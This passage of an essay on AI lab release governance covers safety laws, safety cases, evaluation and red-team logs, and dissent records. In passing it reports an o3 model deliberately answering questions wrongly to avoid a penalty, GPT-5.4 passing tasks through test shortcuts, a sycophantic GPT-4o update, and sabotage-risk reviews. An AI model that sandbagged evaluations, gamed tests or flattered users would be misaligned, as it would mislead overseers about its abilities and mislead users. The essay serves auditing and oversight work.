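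SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is not much money for a large lab, but it attaches a penalty to claims that labs could otherwise make with little consequence. Unfortunately, it also gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is hard to prove that a lab broke a vague promise.

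New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act will require large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

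The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger record-keeping duty. Developers would have had to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for third parties to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment brought the act closer to California's law. Anyone preparing for January should check that any summary they use covers the amended text.

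Labs can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached so far, somewhat like Marlow's forecasts.

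The chapter's most useful requirement is the Safety and Security Model Report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give it to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, before putting the model on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe "how the decision to proceed" was made, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. This last duty is the closest any of the three sets of rules comes to requiring a decision record.

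Signatories must also keep detailed records of their risk management, including key decisions, for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But they can wait to compile this material until the AI Office asks for it. That saves paperwork, but a lab could use the delay to revise its stated reasons after the decision. The public sees only summaries, which signatories publish only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

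The code dates from July 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

OpenAI's public framework promises a justification that covers the first two duties, but it does not promise a description of how OpenAI reached the decision. The framework is only a summary, so OpenAI may well include that description in its Model Reports. The AI Office can check whether it does, and should look for a description that would not fit OpenAI's previous release equally well.

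### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI has also begun to require more of itself than these laws do. Its September guidelines apply the idea of a safety case to training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

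*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The training team writes a case for the run, covering how it trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to verify the case's contents. If a new problem, such as a fresh security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

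As written, this is a good procedure. Someone has the job of objecting, the authors have to answer, and any of several people can change the outcome. But it governs training, and the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so an outsider should ask to see a completed dissent report with the team's response.

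OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and re-examines the alerts its monitoring raised during staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

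The alerts from staff use are especially valuable for a decision record because OpenAI can't fully plan what they will show. The record should give the number of alerts, what the reviewers concluded about them, and whether any led to a change. It should also give the dates of the two reviews, because if a lab approves staff use and public release on the same afternoon, staff use can't have informed the decision to release.

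### How a safety case became paperwork

People may learn to fill in these documents without thinking. This has happened in an industry with far more experience of safety cases than AI labs have.

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

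In that report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, this assumption shaped the work, which aimed to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe rather than to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave compared the task to archaeology.

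The inquiry found that BAE Systems, which drew up the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. BAE had not properly assessed the fire hazard around the hot pipe, which the defence ministry's project team later classed as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* cites Haddon-Cave's broader finding that a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases had problems.

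The safety case could fail without everyone involved being dishonest. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, so they treated the analysis as a formality. AI labs can make the same mistake. After releasing ten models without a disaster, a lab can easily assume that the eleventh is "safe anyway", and its staff may then write hundreds of pages in good faith without seriously considering a different decision.

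The format can make this worse. Haddon-Cave (2017) reminded a nuclear industry audience in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the Review had recommended discouraging the ubiquitous use of PowerPoint. A release decision is also better written in full sentences, because a slide can put a test result above the word "approved" without anyone having to explain how the result led to the approval.

### Why advance criteria are harder to hollow out

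The best reply to the Nimrod example is that a lab can commit in advance to stopping the release if it gets a certain result. The Nimrod safety case included no such commitment. Suppose the ministry had announced in 2001 that it would ground the fleet if any catastrophic fire hazard remained unassessed at the end of the project. Somebody would then have had to assess the hazard, ground the aircraft, or overrule the criterion under their own name. Any of these would have been harder to do without thinking than accepting a long report.

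Medicine provides some evidence that advance commitments change what people report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register that outcome publicly in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop fits the suspicion that earlier researchers had sometimes chosen their main outcome after seeing the data.

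A lab can still make its criteria meaningless. It can set a threshold that no model will reach, weaken the test, change the threshold after seeing the score, or declare an exception. The forecasts help expose an unreachable threshold, and old versions of the criteria sheet help expose changes to it. Somebody at least has to sign an exception. Weak tests are the hardest to spot from the decision record alone, because a score of 2 out of 40 looks the same whether the model was incapable or the testers barely tried.

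Criteria are also much stronger evidence of deliberation when a model fails them and the lab changes its plans, as Marlow did. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of labs that deliberate end up with a record like this, but only 1% of labs that don't deliberate do. The likelihood ratio is 15, so an observer who started at 50% should now be 94% confident that the lab deliberated. If Tern had passed, the same careful paperwork would be far less convincing, because a lab that intended to ignore a failure would also have willingly published a pass.

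Labs can base release criteria on reviewers' judgment even where they can't write useful ones based on test scores. For example, a lab could commit to delaying a release if two of its five reviewers independently find a route to serious harm that the safeguards don't cover. The lab would still rely on the reviewers' judgment, but it would have decided in advance how to act on their findings. This option matters because some labs may object that they can't write useful criteria at all, and Anthropic has already moved from fixed tests towards judgment.

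### The auditors' test

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because shareholders never see the work that their conclusions depend on. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for audit files in its standard AS 1215. The file must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

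Several of the rules for audit files would suit a release decision well. Auditors must keep any information about significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion. They must close the file shortly after issuing their report. After that they can't delete anything, and they can add documents only if they record the date, the reason and who added them. If the file doesn't show that they did some work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove it. They must keep the file for seven years.

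A lab can try the same test on itself by giving the file to a competent person who had no part in the release. Without talking to anyone, that person has to say what the options were, which result would have stopped the launch, who decided and why. Marlow's one-page record would not pass alone. The reader would also need the criteria sheet, version 2 of the test report and the results of the 60 requests in other languages. With those attached, the reader could follow the whole decision and disagree with it. The empty record has no supporting documents to attach and doesn't contain anything the reader could dispute.

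Auditors have sometimes evaded these rules. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after the US Securities and Exchange Commission found, among other things, that staff had obtained stolen information about which audits the board planned to inspect. They then revised the files for some of those audits after issuing the audit reports. The staff knew what a good file looked like and still had access to their own files. A lab that stores its decision records on its own servers has the same opportunity unless someone outside can prove what they contained on the day of the decision.

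## Keeping red-team and evaluation logs that outsiders can check

According to Marlow's decision record, Tern took over 9 of 40 practice networks, and the filter blocked 41 of 60 attack requests in languages other than English. Outsiders have little reason to trust those numbers unless Marlow can produce the tests behind them. A red-team log records attempts to make a model do harm, and an evaluation log records runs of a standard test. Readers of either log should be able to see what happened in each attempt without relying on a summary.

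### What an entry holds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into what the model received, what it did at each step and what it finally produced. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision, because graders make mistakes too. Someone checking a release decision also needs to know, for example, who ran the test, how hard they tried and what the lab did about the result.

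Here is how Marlow might log one of the 60 requests.

| Field | Marlow's entry | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Tern build 41, filter version 7 | The version that customers use |
| Date | 12 May, 10:42 | Computing records |
| Tester | J. Lind, security team | An interview with Lind |
| Effort | Five wordings, 25 minutes | Other entries from that morning |
| Input and output | Full text in a restricted archive | The archived text |
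| Result | Filter did not block; Tern gave usable help | A second person's grading |
| Severity | High, on the scale of 2 April | The scale as Marlow wrote it before testing |
| Action | Ticket 318; filter version 8; passed retest on 3 June | The ticket and the retest entry |

Logs of automated tests need more detail about effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the number of attempts, the time, the cost, the tools and safeguards in place, and the number of tokens used (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, adds conflicts of interest, which would matter if, for example, a tester's bonus depended on the launch date.

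### Following a finding to the decision

An outsider can follow the ticket from this entry to the engineers' change, then to filter version 8, then to the retest. The retest should include new requests as well as the original one, because engineers can make a filter block one exact request without fixing the underlying weakness.

The outsider can also start from the decision record and check the log against it. To match R. Osei's objection, the log should contain 60 entries from 12 May, 19 of them failures. If it contains 25 failures, somebody has to explain the difference.

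A good log is strong evidence that a lab tested its model but weak evidence that it deliberated. A lab with careful testers and a CEO who ignores them would have an excellent log. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of labs that deliberate keep a thorough log, and 60% of labs that don't deliberate do too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab deliberated should raise that to 60% after seeing a thorough log. Now suppose the observer also finds messages in which the people deciding on the release discussed the failed tests before they decided. If, among labs with thorough logs, 70% of those that deliberated would have such messages and 10% of those that didn't would, the observer should raise the estimate to 91%.

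Marlow's CEO and head of security read the test report on 11 May, but staff didn't run the tests in other languages until 12 May, so the two executives must have learned about those tests some other way. To establish that they knew before the decision at 16:20 on 13 May, the outsider should look for a message from Osei or ask each executive separately about the conversation.

Labs could publish some of this timing information. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They ask labs to state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, so a lab that followed the standard would have to disclose if it had only three hours. They also ask labs to describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

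### Testing one version and releasing another

A log can be accurate and complete but describe a different model from the one people use. Labs often test a snapshot, a saved copy of a model that is still in training, and then train it further. After release they can also change the filters or the hidden instructions without changing the model's name.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested in a way that let customers request the same one. Anthropic met this criterion only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety document. One researcher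 scored all nine companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence for those scores.

Outsiders can't always tell which version of a model a lab's published results came from. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request a dated version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which dated version had produced the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

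Labs could fix much of this by identifying each deployment with a code computed from its contents, as Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, does. A tester who notes the code can later check that the model is identical. A lab's code would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions, since changing those can matter as much as changing the model.

It is also useful to test other versions, because testing a model without its safeguards shows what a criminal could do after getting around them, and testing an early snapshot gives people more time to respond. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which it could compare with its own results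 for the snapshots and the final versions. McCaslin and colleagues ask a lab that tested only earlier or alternative versions to estimate how those versions' abilities differ from the released model's. Marlow could do better by repeating its most important tests on the final version, which would make most of that estimate unnecessary.

### Weak effort

The decision record can't show whether a low score came from an incapable model or a weak test, but the log often can.

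The effort a lab puts into testing a model makes a large difference to the results. In tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, increasing a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, as OpenAI notes, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A lab that stopped at 10 million tokens would have learned little about what a well-funded attacker could do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that match the capabilities of the people who might misuse it.

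Models can fail tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and another in which a scoring bug led testers to underestimate a Claude model by 16%. They also read the logs of a test set of airline customer-service tasks and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the test to understate by nearly 50% how reliably the best models could succeed in five out of five attempts. A model may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's o3 once reasoned, in text that the testers could read, that it should answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty.

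An outsider should therefore read the failures at least as closely as the successes. Tern failed to take over 31 of the 40 networks. If the log shows that 12 of those runs ended because time ran out, Tern could have taken over anywhere from 9 to 21 networks with more time. Marlow's stopping result was 5, so this would not have changed its decision about public release. But if Tern had taken over only 3 networks, the 12 unfinished runs would have been the most important entries in the log, because two more successes would have reached the stopping result.

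This kind of reading is practical for many tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes it as a quality check before interpreting any result. Its worked example has 400 runs, ten for each of 40 cybersecurity tasks.

### Summaries kinder than the results

A summary can mislead even when every number in it is correct. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report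 came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it. Still, anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

Leaving out a comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

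The log should record each correction in its own entry. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a person would need. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The correction seems reasonable, but a lab has a motive to make many corrections like it, since a less capable model is easier to release. Each entry should include the original result, the corrected one, the reason for the change and the name of whoever made it. An outsider should also ask whether the reviewers looked as hard for unfair failures as for unearned successes.

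### What published reports leave out

Most outsiders never see a log and have to judge the testing from published reports. STREAM gives them a checklist of 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with feedback from 23 outside experts. STREAM measures how well a lab reports its tests, so a lab that fully describes a bad test can still score highly.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific findings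 that would have changed the conclusion.

The last omission matters most because deliberation requires that some finding could have changed the result. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse. But they came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 earlier works to decide what a report should disclose about how testing was done. They proposed a standard summary, the audit card, which covers details such as who the testers were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. They then scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025. Only 7 stated the testers' access and resources, and only 3 covered the testers' conflicts of interest, their contracts or how the lab chose them. None stated when its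 results would stop applying, such as after further training of the model.

The largest of these studies, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. Most of the results have little to do with danger. The study found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, it required only two settings, the randomness of the model's answers and their maximum length. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and test. For these pairs, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers gave none.

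Independent checks are also rare. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs they examined had results from only one party. Several organisations had published the same measurement in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

If a public report omits an evaluation setting, that is only weak evidence that the log omits it too, because the lab may have recorded the setting without publishing it. Outsiders should ask the lab for it. If the lab can't produce a setting as basic as the maximum answer length, that suggests its record-keeping is poor.

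### Altered entries

Outsiders who do get access to a log rarely have time to check all of it. Suppose Marlow's full log has 5,000 entries, and somebody has altered 2% of them, perhaps by lowering the severity ratings. A random entry has a 0.98 chance of being genuine, so the chance that 150 random entries are all genuine is

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

To have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered entry, an outsider should check roughly 3 divided by the share of entries altered, choosing them at random. That means 60 entries if somebody altered 5% of the log, and 300 if they altered 1%.

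The outsider has to choose which entries to check, and should choose them after receiving the log so that the lab can't prepare them. For each entry, the outsider compares it with the archived text, grades the result again and perhaps asks the tester about it. If the outsider would recognise an altered entry only half the time, the chance of catching an altered entry falls from 95% to 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 300 entries.

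Random sampling works badly against a lab that needs to change only one result. If one entry out of 5,000 is false, a sample of 150 will include it 3% of the time. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, financial auditors must examine items individually wherever they can't justify the risk of missing an error. For Tern, that would mean checking all 40 network runs and all 300 filter tests, because those determined whether Marlow could release the model publicly. Outsiders could sample the rest.

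When the archived text for a chosen entry is missing, auditors check whether counting that entry as wrong would change their conclusion. If it would, they look for other evidence. They also consider what the missing text implies about the record keepers' honesty.

### Deleted entries

None of this helps if the lab has deleted the bad results. Suppose Marlow ran 5,100 tests and removed the 100 worst. The remaining 5,000 entries are all genuine, so an outsider could check every one and find nothing wrong.

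Auditors have the same problem with sales that a company never recorded. The PCAOB explains that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, and that auditors should sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

An outsider can check whether an AI lab's test log is complete by comparing it with the lab's computing records. Every test uses computing time, and the system that runs the model usually records when each job started and how much it used. If Marlow's computing records list all 5,100 runs but its log omits 100 of them, an outsider who picks 150 runs at random from the computing records and looks for the matching log entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the log and the computing records share an identifier for each run,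 a computer can compare the complete lists in seconds and find all 100.

Whoever keeps the log must not control the list it is checked against. A bill from an outside cloud provider works well. Records from the lab's own data centre are weaker evidence, though altering them would still require another team's help. Contractors' invoices can be used to check tests done by people. If a red-teaming firm billed Marlow for 30 days in April and the log shows its testers at work on 22, the outsider can ask the firm about the other eight. The testers may have spent those days planning and writing, and the firm should have its own notes.

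Some entries will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a crashed job or a trial run to check that a test works. A lab can avoid suspicion by logging these runs too, with a line on why each one ended. It could also prove cryptographically that a particular test ran, but that would not reveal any tests it left out.

Computing records show that a job ran, but often not what it was for. A lab could label a test with damaging results as ordinary development work, so the outsider should ask for records of all use of the model before release and have the lab explain any large jobs missing from the log. A test that the lab decided to skip will appear in neither the computing records nor the log, so the outsider should also compare the log with the tests planned in the criteria sheet.

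## Recording dissent

A dissent record sets out who objected to a decision, on what grounds, and how the lab answered. Outsiders need one because a test log can show that Tern's filter failed in other languages, but not who at Marlow thought those failures should stop the launch. Marlow's decision record contains a short dissent record, which covers R. Osei's objection to the English-only filter test and the 60 extra requests that staff tried in response.

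### Why an answered objection is strong evidence

The person who raised an objection can contradict a false account of it. Anyone who invents a complaint from Osei needs Osei to cooperate, and anyone who softens a real one risks being exposed if someone asks Osei. A lab that has already fixed its launch date also has a reason to keep serious objections off paper, because a memo warning that Tern could help a criminal will be damaging in court if Tern later does so.

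The answer to an objection matters as much as the objection. "We take this concern seriously" could follow any complaint, so it is little evidence of deliberation. Testing the filter on 60 new requests took staff time on the day before the decision, and nobody could know in advance how many it would block. People seldom look for awkward information about a decision they can no longer change, so the extra test suggests the outcome was still open. An outsider should still ask what Marlow would have done if the filter had blocked all 60.

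Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of labs that deliberated can show a written objection with a reply, and so can 50% of labs that didn't, because a language model can write both. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so seeing these documents should raise an observer's confidence that the lab deliberated from 50% to 58%. Now suppose the observer also questions the objector alone, and the objector confirms having raised the point and received that reply before the decision. If 50% of labs that deliberated would pass both checks and only 5% of the others would, the ratio is 10, and an observer who started at 50% should be 91% confident.

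A lab can plant a mild objection so it can answer it. Outsiders can catch this by asking whether the objection, if correct, would have changed the decision to release the model. A complaint about the wording of the system card, for example, would not have changed it.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a draft of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing models at the Critical level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and he says OpenAI then made that commitment. His account is good evidence that the policy was open to change, particularly because he later resigned over the company's leadership and had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

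A lab's answer to dissent can also count against it. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn about weak security around the models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. In that reply, they treated the release date as fixed and the monitoring as adjustable, without disputing the warning. One would expect this from a lab whose schedule was not open to objections. The executives may have had better reasons that they left out of those emails, and OpenAI could help its case by disclosing them.

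### What an empty record means

If a lab's dissent record for a release is blank, everyone may have agreed, staff may have been afraid to object, or they may have had nowhere to record an objection.

A lack of written objections is much stronger evidence that nobody objected in a lab where people feel safe than in one where they are afraid. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that nobody objected to a release and that four people did. Each objector has an 80% chance of putting the objection in writing if people at the lab feel safe, but only a 10% chance if they are afraid.

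| Situation | Chance that four objectors all leave no record | Confidence, given a blank record, that nobody objected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feel safe | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Staff are afraid | 66% | 60% |
| No channel exists | 100% | 50% |

The 99.8% is too high because the calculation assumes that the four decide independently. In practice, one respected colleague's silence can lead the rest to stay silent too. A blank record is still informative if people at the lab speak freely, but not if the lab has no channel for dissent.

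An outsider can often find out which kind of lab it is. If the same channel collected eleven complaints about other matters last year, people use it. The outsider can also ask what happened to the last few people who objected to a launch. Saunders writes that many or all of those who spoke up about Critical models have since left OpenAI. People leave for many reasons, but the colleagues who remain may conclude that objecting is risky. Former employees are also worth interviewing if they haven't signed agreements that keep them quiet.

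### Four ways to record dissent

A lab can collect dissent in several ways, and each one is easy to stage if nobody outside looks closely.

| Form | What it captures best | How a lab can stage it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named vote | Where each person stood at the end | Settle the matter privately and vote afterwards, or fill the group with allies | Who chose the voters, and what they wrote before the meeting |
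| Written objection with a reply | The reasons, and whether anyone dealt with them | Invite a mild objection that is easy to answer | Whether the objector accepts the record, and what changed |
| Assigned critic | Weaknesses that nobody else had a reason to look for | Pick someone junior or friendly and allow them an afternoon | The critic's time, access and later career |
| Anonymous poll | Doubts that people won't sign | Ask a vague question, or ask only the launch team | The exact wording, who received it and who counted the answers |

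Named votes make everyone take a position, but they also hide a lot of disagreement. The economist Ellen Meade (2005) compared votes with transcripts at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, in the years when Alan Greenspan chaired it. Members voiced disagreement about 30% of the time in the discussion before the vote, but formally dissented only about 7.5% of the time. A unanimous vote to release a model therefore gives outsiders only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

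Written objections preserve the reasons for dissent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has run a programme for written objections for decades. An employee who disagrees with an established position of the agency can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of three, including one member picked by the employee, then reviews it independently. A senior manager decides the case based on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. Once the case is closed, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

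In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand newly identified earthquake risks. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but the agency had to answer a specific technical argument in writing, and anyone who reads the exchange can judge how good the answer was.

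This programme deals with positions the agency has already taken, so a differing professional opinion usually can't show that the original decision was open. Under the commission's separate non-concurrence process, an employee who is asked to approve a draft can refuse and explain why, and the explanation and the reply go with the draft to whoever signs it. An AI lab that wants to prove it deliberated should copy the non-concurrence process first, because it lets the decider see the objection before deciding.

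Colleagues expect an assigned critic to object, so they shouldn't take it personally. OpenAI's dissent reports on training runs work this way. But a critic who is only playing a part may be less useful than one who means it. In an experiment published by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups facing a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate's arguments tended to make people think of more support for their existing view. Labs can reduce this problem by assigning the job to someone who already has doubts.

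Anonymous polls show whether silence comes from agreement or fear. If nobody objects by name but five of twelve people say anonymously that they would delay the release, the lab has a problem with its model and also with its meetings, where people aren't voicing their objections. Anonymity is hard in small groups because a manager can often guess who the lone objector is.

Survey researchers have a trick for this, called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer "delay" whatever they think, and on tails they answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "delay" was sincere, but the group's views can still be estimated:

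share who would delay = 2 × (share answering "delay") − 1

If 26 of 40 people answer "delay", the estimated share who want a delay is 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 30%. The coin tosses make this imprecise, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the method can distinguish a few doubters from a majority but can't count them exactly. The method is also useless for a committee of seven. The poll collects no reasons, so the lab still needs somebody to put the objection into words.

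### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has a standing team of critics. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for weaknesses in the company's own arguments that its models are safe.

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside a separate review by the Stress-Testing team, which broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

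Because an outsider saw an earlier version, the team's review is stronger evidence than the polite self-criticism any company could publish. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of the report with METR on 20 August and an unredacted draft of the team's review shortly afterwards. METR also received the redacted version, so it could have noticed if Anthropic had cut the sharpest criticisms, though it did not publish a comparison of the two.

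METR, which agreed that the risk was low, also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or about anything it relied on, such as the system card for Opus 4. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

The reply is narrower than the question. It would still be true if an employee had complained that the report's argument was wrong but hadn't alleged that anyone broke the policy. The absence of reports could also mean that staff were afraid to make them. The question was still well worth asking, because Anthropic had to commit to a specific statement that a former employee could later contradict, and lying to METR would have been riskier than saying nothing. Future reviewers could ask for the number of complaints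 of any kind about the report, and for the date and outcome of each.

The case is also limited as evidence about releases, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, before it sent METR the draft. The Stress-Testing team's review could change the report and future practice, but not those two launches. A lab that wants credit for deliberating about a release needs to conduct a review like this one and give an outsider the critics' first draft before the launch.

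### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest public case of a lab hearing doubts before a launch and going ahead anyway. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

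Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from a longer explanation that OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and the testers mostly worried about changes in tone and style, so nobody described the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

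The positive trial results were little evidence against the testers' objection. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. People often like being flattered, so a more flattering model will tend to do better in a trial that measures whether users like it, even if the testers were right. Someone might have noticed this by writing down the objection and asking whether the results would look different if the testers were right.

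OpenAI's account suggests that it did deliberate, at least a little. It says it considered holding the update back and knew about the testers' doubts. Companies seldom make up stories about wrongly overruling their own experts, so the central admission is fairly credible. But OpenAI wrote the account after the public had noticed the problem, and left out how many testers had doubts, when they raised them, who overruled them and whether anybody replied. A dissent record from the week of the launch would have included all four details.

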